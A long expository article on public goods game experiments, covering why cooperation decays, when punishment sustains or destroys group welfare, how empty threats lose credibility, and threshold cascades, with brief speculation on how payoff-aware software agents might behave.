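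Other groups saw both their own earnings and the others' contributions. Their contributions fell 1.5 points a round faster than those of people who saw only the others' contributions, although anyone who understood the rules could have worked out their earnings from that information. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for learning. The experiment is less conclusive about whether players respond to one another. Seeing others' contributions sped up the decline by an estimated 0.9 points a round compared with seeing nothing. That difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison without information had only 21 groups, and the results are compatible with an effect of more than 2 points.

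Researchers can also replace the other players with computers, as Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban did in 2002. Nobody benefits from tokens given to a computer, so kindness is no reason to give any. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, 82 per cent of participants still contributed when playing with computers, giving 8.2 tokens on average. After the nine rounds with people, they gave the computers less, and the drop was largest among those who had seen their own earnings.

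### Replies from the other side

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, suggest that people may give to computers because of a social norm. They made sure participants passed a quiz on the incentives before playing, and by their measure no more than 4 per cent misunderstood the game.

That figure depends heavily on which question participants are asked. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74 per cent of the participants in Wang and colleagues' second study passed the quiz but then wrongly answered a question about whether a player's most profitable contribution in a single round depends on what the others give. The best contribution doesn't change, because a contributed token always returns 0.4 to its owner. *Insufficient evidence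 to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) adds that the study had no comparison group with fewer quiz questions, so it cannot show that better instruction removed the confusion.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) provides stronger evidence against the view that people contribute mainly because they misunderstand the payoffs. The researchers told some participants which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group, and did not tell the others. This information had no statistically significant effect on willingness to cooperate conditionally, or on contributions and beliefs in a repeated game. If ignorance of the payoffs were the main reason for giving, the information should have cut contributions sharply.

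*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2012) compared the standard game with one in which players had limited information, and found that simple learning could not reproduce the pattern of contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators. But *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) found that conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were made clearer.

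These last results are hard to reconcile, and neither explanation accounts for all the evidence. Learning clearly affects how fast contributions fall. But Granulo and colleagues' result makes it unlikely that people cooperate only because they don't know better.

### What to expect from agents that understand the payoffs

The two explanations predict very different behavior from a software agent that knows from the first round that it loses 0.6 of every token it contributes.

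If cooperation in human groups decays mostly because people are learning how the game works, a self-interested agent of this kind, which already understands the game, would show no gradual decline. Without punishment or some other future benefit, it would contribute nothing from the start. If a threat of punishment had kept it contributing, it would stop as soon as it concluded that the threat was empty. The half-life of cooperation in human groups would be a poor guide to how quickly such agents stop contributing, because it would mostly reflect how long people take to work out the game.

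If decay comes from conditional cooperation, knowing the payoffs makes little difference. Its speed then depends on how far the agent undercuts the others and how quickly it changes its expectations. An agent that gives 90 per cent of what it last saw others give will halve its contributions in seven rounds. One that matches others exactly can keep cooperating until it meets a free-rider. Agents that fall as far short as the Zurich students, but base their expectations only on the last round, would halve their contributions in about three rounds instead of six.

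Granulo and colleagues' participants are the closest human parallel, and they behaved much like people who had not been told what pays. That makes a gradual decline in cooperation more likely, but only for agents whose cooperation depends on what others do, roughly as people's does. Separate experiments are needed to test whether language models cooperate conditionally.

Agents that learn only from their rewards are more like the people with the black box. They should take longer to learn to free-ride in large groups, where their own choice has little effect on what they earn. If these agents give more after others have given more, that would not show why they do it, because reinforcement learning can produce that pattern too, according to *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita, Takezawa and colleagues, 2017).

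## When does punishment fail to hold cooperation up?

Punishment sometimes fails to stop contributions from falling, and sometimes keeps them high but costs the group more than the extra contributions are worth. In the standard game, each token spent on punishment costs the group 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The group gains only 0.6 tokens from each extra token contributed, so each token spent on punishment has to raise contributions by nearly seven tokens, now or in later rounds, for the group to break even.

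### When punishment is too weak

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, varied the force of punishment, which is the number of tokens the target loses for each token the punisher spends. At the University of London, 120 people played ten rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four. Some could not punish, and the others could punish with a force of 1, 2, 3 or 4.

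| Tokens taken per token spent | Contributions over the ten rounds | Cumulative earnings compared with no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | fell | – |
| 1 | fell | lower throughout |
| 2 | roughly constant | caught up in the last two rounds |
| 3 | rose | ahead from round 7 |
| 4 | rose | ahead from round 4 |

In the last two rounds, 79 per cent of the players without punishment contributed nothing, while 75 per cent of those with the strongest punishment contributed everything. Only six groups played at each punishment strength, so the exact threshold is uncertain. But in every round after the first, average contributions were higher when punishment was stronger.

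The deterrence condition roughly explains why the threshold lies where it does. Suppose three players each spend 2 tokens on punishing a free-rider who has gained 12 by holding back. At a force of 1, the free-rider loses 6 tokens and keeps half the gain. At a force of 2, the loss is 12, which only cancels the gain, and at a force of 3 it is 18, which exceeds it. Weak punishment is also expensive. Taking 12 tokens from a free-rider costs the punishers 12 tokens at a force of 1 but only 3 at a force of 4, and players bought less punishment when it was more expensive. In the published version, Nikiforakis and Normann conclude that below the threshold, groups are worse off when they can punish than when they cannot.

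Egas and Riedl (2005), in *The Economics of Altruistic Punishment and the Demise of Cooperation*, also studied how much punishment costs the punisher and how much it takes from the person punished. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, list that study among the experiments in which groups earned less when they could punish.

A penalty that deters free-riding in one game may be too small in another where free-riding gains more. When four players share a pot multiplied by 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner, so a player gains 12 by keeping all 20 tokens. With 16 players, each token returns only 0.1 and the gain rises to 18. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that punishment loses much of its effect, though not all, when the return per token shrinks as groups grow.

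Players may also become less willing to punish. In an experiment by Fuster and Meier, players punished free-riders less harshly when contributors received a private reward. Average contributions were no higher than without the reward.

### When punishment hits contributors

Players sometimes punish people other than free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. For example, a player who gives 5 tokens and pays to punish someone who gave 15 is punishing antisocially.

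The 1,120 students, in 16 participant pools, differed far more in their antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who gave as much as they did or more, than in how they treated free-riders. Students in Boston hardly ever punished antisocially, while those in some other pools punished such people as harshly as free-riders. The table shows average contributions, in tokens out of 20, for the four pools with the least antisocial punishment and the four with the most.

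| Antisocial punishment | Participant pool | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| | Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| | Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| | St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Most | Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| | Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| | Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| | Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

In five of the 16 pools, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Earlier experiments with a similar design had always found an increase, but researchers had run them in the United States and Western Europe, where antisocial punishment was generally rarer.

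Antisocial punishment weakens the deterrent because a player has to compare the penalty for free-riding with the penalty for contributing. In the standard game, free-riding stops paying only when

(expected penalty for free-riding) − (expected penalty for contributing) > 12.

If free-riders lose 18 tokens and contributors lose nothing, contributing is the better choice. But if contributors lose 9, they end the round with 23 tokens and free-riders with 26, so free-riding is the better choice even though every free-rider gets punished.

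The data fit this reasoning. In pools with more antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less after being punished (a rank correlation of −0.87). Across individual groups, Herrmann and colleagues found that average contributions were 2.2 tokens lower for each extra point of antisocial punishment, or 1.3 tokens lower after adjusting for differences between the pools. Contributions were only about 0.5 tokens higher for each extra point of punishment aimed at lower contributors. These are correlations, and people in uncooperative groups may be readier to punish one another for other reasons.

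Revenge probably explains some antisocial punishment. Players could not see who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Across the 16 pools, the more punishment people received in one round, the more they punished antisocially in the next. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) studied a game in which one stage of punishment could follow another, and found no sign that players used the first stage to punish group members more cooperative than themselves. They infer that antisocial punishment in ordinary experiments is mostly pre-emptive retaliation by players who expect to be punished and have only one chance to punish. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including a wish to come out ahead, resentment of people whose generosity makes one look bad, and hostility to strangers.

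Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where residents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. This correlation comes from only 16 pools of student participants, and it doesn't show that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment.

### When the punished can hit back

In most of these experiments, anonymity protected punishers from retaliation. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) removed that protection by adding a second stage in which players could punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish. According to an early draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, contributions fell about as fast as in the game without punishment,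 in both fixed and reshuffled groups.

Even a little retaliation can cancel what a punisher gains. Suppose a player spends 2 tokens punishing a free-rider, who spends 2 tokens retaliating. The punisher loses 8 tokens, the 2 spent on punishing and 6 taken by the retaliation. If the free-rider then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, the punisher earns 8 more and only breaks even. Anyone who expects stronger retaliation, or doubts that the free-rider will reform, does better to leave the punishing to somebody else.

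Engelmann and Nikiforakis tested whether groups overcome this over a longer period. They had 120 students at the University of Melbourne play 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, with ten groups in each of three versions of the game. One version had no punishment, and another had the usual single, anonymous punishment stage. In the third, each player kept the same identifying number throughout, everybody saw who had punished whom, and the punishment stages continued until nobody chose to punish or nobody could. These players could retaliate immediately or in a later round, and could punish others for retaliating.

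| Average per player and round | No punishment | Single anonymous stage | Open-ended punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–15 | 5.89 | 12.33 | 12.74 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–30 | 4.45 | 14.76 | 12.53 |
| Tokens spent on punishment, rounds 1–15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Tokens spent on punishment, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

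Contributions were much higher in both versions with punishment than in the version without, so retaliation did not bring them down here. But punishment became rare and earnings rose when there was a single anonymous stage, while players kept punishing each other when punishment was open-ended. Each token spent on punishment costs the group 4 tokens, so open-ended punishment cost about 3.2 tokens per player per round in the second half, compared with 1.2 in the anonymous version. That used up most of the gain from higher contributions, and the remaining gain was not statistically significant.

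Two of the ten groups, caught up in long feuds, did much of the late punishing, and late earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions with punishment. So the experiment is good evidence that retaliation can use up the benefits of cooperation in some groups, but weaker evidence about what happens in a typical group.

It is not clear why contributions collapsed in Nikiforakis's experiment but held up in Melbourne. One possibility is that Nikiforakis's second stage was the last, so other players could not respond when a free-rider retaliated, whereas in the open-ended Melbourne version they could.

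*Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* (Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer, 2016) reports a similar result from a field experiment in a foraging society rather than among students. Punishment and the chance to look good in front of others both raised cooperation, but average earnings rose significantly only when social image was at stake without punishment.

### Testing 360 versions of the game

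Each of these experiments changed one or two features of the game and held the rest fixed, so they cannot show which features matter most or how they combine. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once:

| | What varied |
|---|---|
| Rules | 2 to 20 players; 1 to 30 rounds; contributions of any size or all-or-nothing; tokens that start with the players or already in the pot |
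| Information | chat or no chat; others' earnings visible or hidden; punishers named or anonymous; number of rounds known or unknown |
| Incentives | return of 0.06 to 0.7 per contributed token; punishment or none; rewards or none; the price of both; the force of each |

The 7,100 participants, recruited online, played 360 versions of the game. The versions came in pairs that were identical except that players could punish in only one of them. In a first wave, the researchers spread 320 versions evenly over the possible combinations and ran nearly all of them once. In a second wave, they drew 40 new versions at random and ran each 8 to 12 times to check the first wave's findings more precisely.

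Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' tokens in the first wave and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. To compare earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used a measure they call normalised efficiency:

(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

The earnings in the top line are those left after punishment. In one round of the standard game, a group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody contributes everything. If two players give everything and two give nothing, the group earns 104 tokens and scores 0.5. If its members then spend 6 tokens on punishment, the group loses 24 tokens in total and its score drops to 0, the same as if nobody had contributed.

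On this measure, punishment made the average group worse off. The score fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop was just short of statistical significance.

The results varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, the worst case was a 44 per cent loss, from 0.78 to 0.44, and the best was a 43 per cent gain, from 0.56 to 0.80. These figures come from 20 clusters of similar games, because single runs are too noisy to compare. In the more precise second wave, the worst case was again a 44 per cent loss, but the best was a 29 per cent gain.

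The percentages make the effect on players' earnings look larger than it is, because they leave out the money that a group earns even if nobody contributes. In the standard game, a rise from 0.56 to 0.80 would increase total earnings by about 11 per cent, and a fall from 0.78 to 0.44 would cut them by about 14 per cent. The extremes are also partly due to chance, since Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between games account for only about a third of the variation in measured effects, and sampling error for the rest.

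### Predicting when punishment helps

Alsobay and colleagues then asked whether anyone could predict how a group would do with punishment. They fitted five statistical models to the first wave. Each model took the features of a game, and how efficiently groups played it without punishment, and predicted how efficiently they would play it with punishment. They tested the predictions on the 20 pairs of games in the second wave, which they had not used to fit the models.

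The best model was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks unhelpful terms towards zero, so it can include every pair of features without fitting too much noise. It scored 0.53 on the new games, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average from the first wave. The average guess of 53 academics scored 0.02, that of 500 laypeople scored 0.05, and none of these 553 people individually did better than the model.

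The test covered only twenty games, though, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's advantage over the academics just includes zero. The score also measures how well the model predicted results with punishment, which is easier than predicting how punishment changes them. Groups that do well without punishment may also tend to do well with it.

To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the new games and measured how much the prediction error rose. It rose by 60 per cent when they shuffled whether players could chat, and by 18 per cent when they shuffled whether tokens started with the players or in the pot. The next most important features were, in order, whether contributions had to be all-or-nothing, the number of rounds (11.5 per cent), whether players could see one another's earnings, and whether rewards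 were available (4.6 per cent).

Chat consistently made punishment more beneficial. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that it lets players agree on how much each should give and whom to punish, and so avoid arbitrary or excessive penalties, though the experiment did not test this explanation. At the Boston rates, three contributors would together spend about 8 tokens to take about 25 from a complete free-rider. If they agreed to spend only 5, they would take 15, which is still more than the free-rider's gain of 12, and the group would save about 13 tokens.

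In the model, more rounds made punishment more beneficial only if players could chat, and less so if they could see one another's earnings. In the Melbourne experiment, earnings with anonymous punishment rose over 30 rounds even though the students were not allowed to talk. But they played in groups of four with a force of 3, while the model describes an average over many games, including large groups with weak punishment. More rounds may be enough without chat when the group is small and the penalty is effective.

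Starting the tokens in the pot made punishment more beneficial when players could withdraw any amount, but less beneficial when they had to leave everything in or take everything out.

Knowing the cost and strength of punishment barely improved the predictions, although Nikiforakis and Normann had found that strength determined whether cooperation survived. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the penalty, or that the model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave that hid the effect. There was also less free-riding to deter, since players gave nearly three-quarters of their tokens even without punishment. And a stronger penalty destroys more money each time somebody uses it, so when the outcome is measured in earnings, that loss can offset the gain from deterrence. The result therefore doesn't show that weak punishment deters free-riding as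 well as strong punishment does.

### How much of the classic result survives

Fehr and Gächter's finding that punishment raises contributions holds up well on average, but not always. Punishment had several advantages in their Zurich sessions, where groups were small, penalties were fairly strong, punished participants could barely retaliate, and students seldom punished contributors. When penalties are too small or too much punishment falls on contributors, punishment fails to deter free-riding, and contributions can decline even though people are paying to punish.

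The claim that punishment leaves groups better off is much less certain. It depends on punishment becoming rare once contributions are high, and feuds can prevent that. Someone who looks only at contributions may therefore think that a group like those in Melbourne is doing well.

These experiments do not show how the design of the game and the character of the players together affect whether punishment works. Alsobay and colleagues recruited everyone from two online platforms and did not compare populations, so it is unknown whether chat would have helped punishment sustain cooperation in Athens or Muscat. Abdullah Almaatouq, who co-wrote the paper, warns against applying its findings directly to policy. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in *Science*, he advises policymakers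 to run this kind of experiment in the setting they care about.

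## What happens when a threatened punishment turns out to be empty?

Even the closest experiments do not fully test an empty threat. In one, players could not see the punishment, but it was real. In another, players threatened more punishment than they carried out, but what they carried out was usually enough to deter. Several others removed a punishment openly, so players did not have to discover that it was gone.

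### Punishment that nobody can see

Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment with hidden punishment, run with 132 students from Boston-area universities, shows how long a belief can last without confirmation. After round 10, the players who could not see punishment learned how many tokens they had lost in total, but never in which rounds. A player who free-rode in round 2 therefore made eight more decisions without knowing how many tokens they had lost for it. After hearing their totals, the players played ten more rounds on the same terms.

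Contributions did not decay while punishment was hidden, apart from a slight dip in round 10. Telling participants the total punishment afterwards made no significant difference, and in three of the four hidden-punishment sessions, average contributions were higher in the second ten rounds than in the first.

The threat in these sessions was real, however. Fudenberg and Pathak's regressions imply that for each token a player gave below the others' average, they lost about 1.3 tokens to punishment when it was hidden and 0.5 when it was visible. A player gains 0.6 tokens by holding one back. Hidden punishment was therefore more than enough to deter free-riding. Visible punishment fell slightly short, which may be one reason contributions were lower when punishment was visible.

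If everyone had stopped punishing in round 3, no player could have known that the others had stopped until round 10 was over. Contributions would presumably have stayed high until then, but the experiment can't show what would have happened afterward.

### Threats that players need not carry out

In *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments* (Masclet, Noussair and Villeval, 2013), students in Rennes announced what they would punish, unlike the players in Boston. Before each of 20 rounds, every member of a fixed group of four stated how many punishment points, from 0 to 10, they would assign for each possible contribution from 0 to 20. Players saw the total of the other three members' threats, then contributed, then punished. The threats were not binding. In the main version, each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 2.

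Groups that could threaten contributed 18.19 tokens on average, compared with 16.05 in groups that could punish but not threaten, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Players threatened far more punishment than they carried out. Those who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average had been threatened with about 8 points of punishment from each group member, but received about 4. Over the rounds, the threats grew harsher while the punishment grew milder.

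Even so, these threats were not empty. When three players each assign about 4 points, a free-rider loses nearly 24 tokens, roughly twice the most anyone could gain by holding back. Players who took the threats at face value overestimated the penalty, but the actual penalty would have deterred them anyway.

The results were different when each point took only 1 token from the target. Players threatened about as many points as before. There is weak evidence that they contributed more than groups without threats in the first ten rounds, but there was no significant difference in the last ten. Players may have learned that the threatened punishment didn't hurt much, but Masclet and colleagues did not test that explanation.

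In one version of the experiment, players could catch one another bluffing. After the usual punishment, everyone saw how the others' threats compared with how they had actually punished third parties, and could then punish again. Players punished those who had fallen short of their threats, and the people they punished threatened less in the next round. Contributions averaged 15.95 tokens, about the same as in groups without threats, and earnings were lower, at 23.20 tokens a round compared with 25.84.

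The players received the information and the power to punish bluffers at the same time, so this is not direct evidence that exposing empty threats destroys their effect. They may have stopped believing the threats, or they may have had less to fear because the threats were milder. A contribution of 19 tokens drew an average threat of 2.34 points in this version and 3.77 in the one where players could not check.

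### Does a withdrawn sanction leave people worse than before?

The Zurich groups that lost the power to punish then contributed about as much as groups that had never had it. Some psychologists expect groups that lose it to contribute less than those that never had it. When everyone faces a fine, a person who sees others contribute can attribute it to the fine, and so learns nothing about their goodwill. Once the fine is removed, that person has little reason to expect the others to keep contributing.

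In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder, van Daele and colleagues (2006) found in three experiments that people who had lived under a sanction had less trust in their fellow group members' inner motivation to cooperate than people who had not. The sanction also undermined cooperation where trust had initially been high. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) report that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about what the group could achieve, and suggest that the system's mere presence creates a need to keep it.

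It is much less clear whether contributions fall too. *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009) reports that participants in the 2006 experiments trusted one another less after the sanction was removed but contributed no less than people who had never had one. The participants had received no feedback on what others gave, and Chen and colleagues suspected that seeing people hold back despite a sanction would do more damage. Their own first experiment, with 160 students in Hong Kong, gave feedback after every round. For five rounds, some groups had a penalty of 6 points for anyone who gave fewer than 5 of their 10 points, while others had a six-point bonus for the highest contributor. All groups then played five rounds with neither the penalty nor the bonus.

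Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) registered their hypothesis in advance, then tested punishment alone with 200 students in Japan. Anyone who gave fewer than 10 of their 20 points automatically lost 12 points. After five rounds, the experimenters announced that the deductions were over.

The table gives average contributions as a share of what players had. Chen and colleagues pooled the groups with fines and those with bonuses.

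| Experiment | While the sanction was in force | After its removal | Same rounds in groups that never had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 60% | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, Japan | 71% | 38% | 29% |

Only the Hong Kong students contributed less than people who had never faced a sanction. In the American experiment, all groups first played five rounds without sanctions, so the participants had already seen one another give freely. Mizuno and Shimizu thought this experience might protect cooperation, so they left it out of their design, but they still found no harm. In the first round after the deductions ended, their participants gave about 10 points, compared with 7.6 in the groups that had never had deductions, and the difference over all five rounds was not significant.

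Mizuno and Shimizu's comparison groups gave so little that, as the researchers discuss, there may have been little room for giving to fall further. Still, in laboratory games, withdrawing a sanction most likely leaves about as much cooperation as never having one, but less trust.

### The day-care fine

Outside the laboratory, the best-known case turned out worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents had to collect their children by four in the afternoon, but their contract did not mention what would happen if they were late. From week 5, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels, less than three dollars at the time, for each child whom a parent collected more than ten minutes late. At the start of week 17, a notice on the board cancelled the fine. Average late arrivals per centre and week,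 worked out from the weekly counts, were:

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first four weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness had already more than doubled while the fine was in force, and cancelling the fine did not bring it back down.

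One of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations is that the fine showed parents the threat of harsher punishment was empty. Before the fine, parents did not know how the owner would react if they were often late, and some may have feared losing their child's place. In the model, an owner is either severe, and able to expel a child, or mild, and able only to charge a fine. Parents at first think the two are equally likely, so they limit how often they are late. When the owner introduces a small fine, they conclude that she is mild and that a fine is the worst they face. Being late is worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they come late as often as they like. Cancelling the fine gives them no reason to think she is severe.

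The timing fits this account, since late arrivals rose over three or four weeks rather than jumping when the notice went up. One would expect that pattern if parents tried being a little later, saw that nothing else happened, and tried again.

Another explanation also fits the figures. Parents may at first have thought the teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour they should not abuse, and later that she was providing a service at a price. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data don't show which explanation is right. Their follow-up, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, recorded each family separately but doesn't settle the question either. Lateness again rose when the fine was introduced, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The increase under the fine was largest among families that had been late most often before it.

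A fine can also work as intended. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. Any of these differences from Haifa could explain the result.

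### What one unpunished case does to a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly a belief like the Haifa parents' could give way. Suppose a player gains 12 tokens by free-riding and is 90 per cent sure that enforcement is real. Real enforcement catches 80 per cent of free-riders and takes 18 tokens from each, while hollow enforcement never catches anyone. The player expects to lose 0.9 × 0.8 × 18, or about 13 tokens, by free-riding, which is more than the 12 gained, and so contributes.

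Then the player sees somebody free-ride and go unpunished. Out of 100 cases of free-riding, enforcement would be real in 90, and in 18 of those the free-rider would escape by luck. Enforcement would be hollow in the other 10, and all 10 free-riders would escape. So 18 of the 28 escapes happen under real enforcement, and the player's confidence that enforcement is real falls to about 64 per cent (18/28). The expected penalty falls to about 9.3 tokens, which is less than the gain from free-riding.

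| Unpunished cases seen | Confidence, starting from 90% | Expected penalty (tokens) | Confidence, starting from 99% | Expected penalty (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 13.0 | 99% | 14.3 |
| 1 | 64% | 9.3 | 95% | 13.7 |
| 2 | 26% | 3.8 | 80% | 11.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.0 | 44% | 6.4 |

A player who starts out 99 per cent sure that enforcement is real keeps contributing after one unpunished case and stops after two. Each unpunished case divides the odds that enforcement is real by five, because a free-rider is five times as likely to escape when enforcement is hollow. The threat stops deterring once those odds fall below 5 to 1, or about 83 per cent. Anyone who starts below 25 to 1, about 96 per cent, therefore gives up after a single case, including a player who starts at 90 per cent, or 9 to 1. A player who starts at 99.9 per cent stops after four.

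An enforcer who seldom misses loses more credibility from a single miss than one who misses often. Suppose real enforcement caught only 40 per cent of free-riders but took 36 tokens from each. The average penalty would be the same, but escapes would be fairly common, so a single escape would lower confidence that enforcement is real only from 90 to 84 per cent. The expected penalty would then be about 12.2 tokens, still just enough to deter.

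All this assumes that players know when a free-rider has escaped, which they do not if each sees only their own punishment.

### Who would test the threat?

As long as everybody contributes, nobody sees free-riding go unpunished, so the group can go on falsely believing that it would be punished. Fudenberg and Levine described this in 1993 as a self-confirming equilibrium. Whether it lasts depends on whether anybody thinks free-riding is worth trying.

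In the example, a player who is 90 per cent sure loses about 1 token on average by free-riding once. But a player who gets away with it can do it again. Suppose the player free-rides until the first punishment and contributes from then on. Over *T* rounds, the average gain compared with contributing throughout is

12 × (1 − *c*) × *T* − 3 × *c* × (1 − 0.2^*T*)

where *c* is the initial confidence that enforcement is real. The first part is what the player gains if enforcement is hollow, and the second is what the player loses on average if it is real. With *c* at 90 per cent, testing pays if at least three rounds remain. With *c* at 99 per cent, it takes 25.

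In a ten-round game, then, a player who is 99 per cent sure the threat is real would never test it on purpose, so an empty threat could work until the end. In a 50-round game, the same player should test it at once. The formula assumes that the other players keep contributing and that one punishment settles whether the threat is real. It also leaves out mistakes, which could reveal that the threat is empty without anyone meaning to test it.

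When everyone can see what happens to a player who tests the threat, each player would also rather someone else took the risk. Testing is then itself a public good, and players may put it off for longer than the formula suggests.

### Enforcers with a reputation to protect

An enforcer who would rather not punish may still do so to hide that weakness from others who are watching, as the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in a 1982 model of a chain store. The chain faces possible competitors one town at a time. A tough chain prefers to fight a newcomer with a price war, while a weak one would rather give way. But if a weak chain ever gives way, all the remaining competitors will know that it is weak and move in, so it fights early newcomers at a loss.

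Suppose a newcomer gains *b* if the store gives way and loses 1 − *b* if it fights, with *b* between 0 and 1. When *n* possible newcomers are left, the next one stays out if it thinks the probability that the store is tough is above *b*^*n*. If *b* is one half and ten are left, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent is enough. When only one is left, the probability has to be above 50 per cent. A very small chance of toughness therefore deters almost every newcomer at the beginning, but the effect wears off towards the end, when a weak store has little left to protect.

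If weak enforcers never punished, a single punishment would prove that the threat was real. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a punishment is much weaker evidence, because a weak enforcer also punishes as long as doing so protects enough future deterrence. A single failure to punish proves that the enforcer is weak, because a tough one always punishes.

### One enforcer or many

A lapse in punishment affects more people when they rely on the same enforcer. Suppose 100 players in 25 groups of four are each 90 per cent sure that enforcement is real, and all see one free-rider go unpunished. If a single enforcer covers every group, everyone's confidence drops to 64 per cent, and free-riding looks profitable to all 100. If each group has its own enforcer, and one enforcer's resolve is no evidence of another's, only the four players in the free-rider's group have reason to change their minds.

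Players may well suspect that the enforcers are alike, for example because they share a budget or take orders from the same office. Suppose that a player in another group thinks there is a chance *q* that all the enforcers are equally real or equally hollow, and otherwise regards them as unrelated. After the lapse, this player's confidence in their own enforcer is

0.64 × *q* + 0.90 × (1 − *q*)

This falls below the 83 per cent needed for deterrence once *q* exceeds about 26 per cent, so separate enforcers contain the damage only if people are fairly sure they are separate.

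In Kreps and Wilson's model, a shared enforcer has more reason to punish the first offender, even at a loss, because it has many future offenders to deter. An enforcer responsible for one small group has fewer to deter and may give way sooner. On this reasoning, a shared enforcer should lapse less often, but each lapse does more harm.

Dividing enforcement among several punishers gives no protection when deterrence requires all of them to punish. This is the case in the standard game if each of the three punishers spends only 2 tokens. Even if each group has its own enforcer, the other 96 players may cut their contributions if they interact with the four who have stopped giving, regardless of what they believe about punishment.

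## How does one unpunished free-rider tip a whole population?

An unpunished free-rider directly affects only the few players who share a group with them or hear about it. Cooperation collapses across the population only if the effect spreads. Players may stop contributing because enough others have stopped or because too few people are still willing to punish, or they may treat their next partner as badly as the last one treated them. Models of these processes differ widely in how fast this happens, but in all of them a single free-rider may change nothing. The outcome depends on whether the population is past its tipping point, the share of free-riders or missing enforcers beyond which cooperation collapses on its own.

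### A cascade that one person can stop

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options, such as whether or not to join a riot or strike. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person does. The model also applies to public goods games, which he did not study, if each player either contributes or free-rides.

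Suppose each of 100 players starts free-riding after seeing a certain number of others do it, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The player with threshold 0 free-rides without any example to follow. That is enough for the player with threshold 1, those two are enough for the player with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped contributing. If the player with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first player would still free-ride, but the other 99 would keep contributing because each of them needs to see at least two free-riders.

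The share of free-riders in the next round is the share of players whose thresholds are no higher than the current level of free-riding. Applying this rule to four groups of 100 gives these numbers of free-riders:

| Thresholds in the group | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player at each number from 0 to 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| The same, with threshold 1 raised to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
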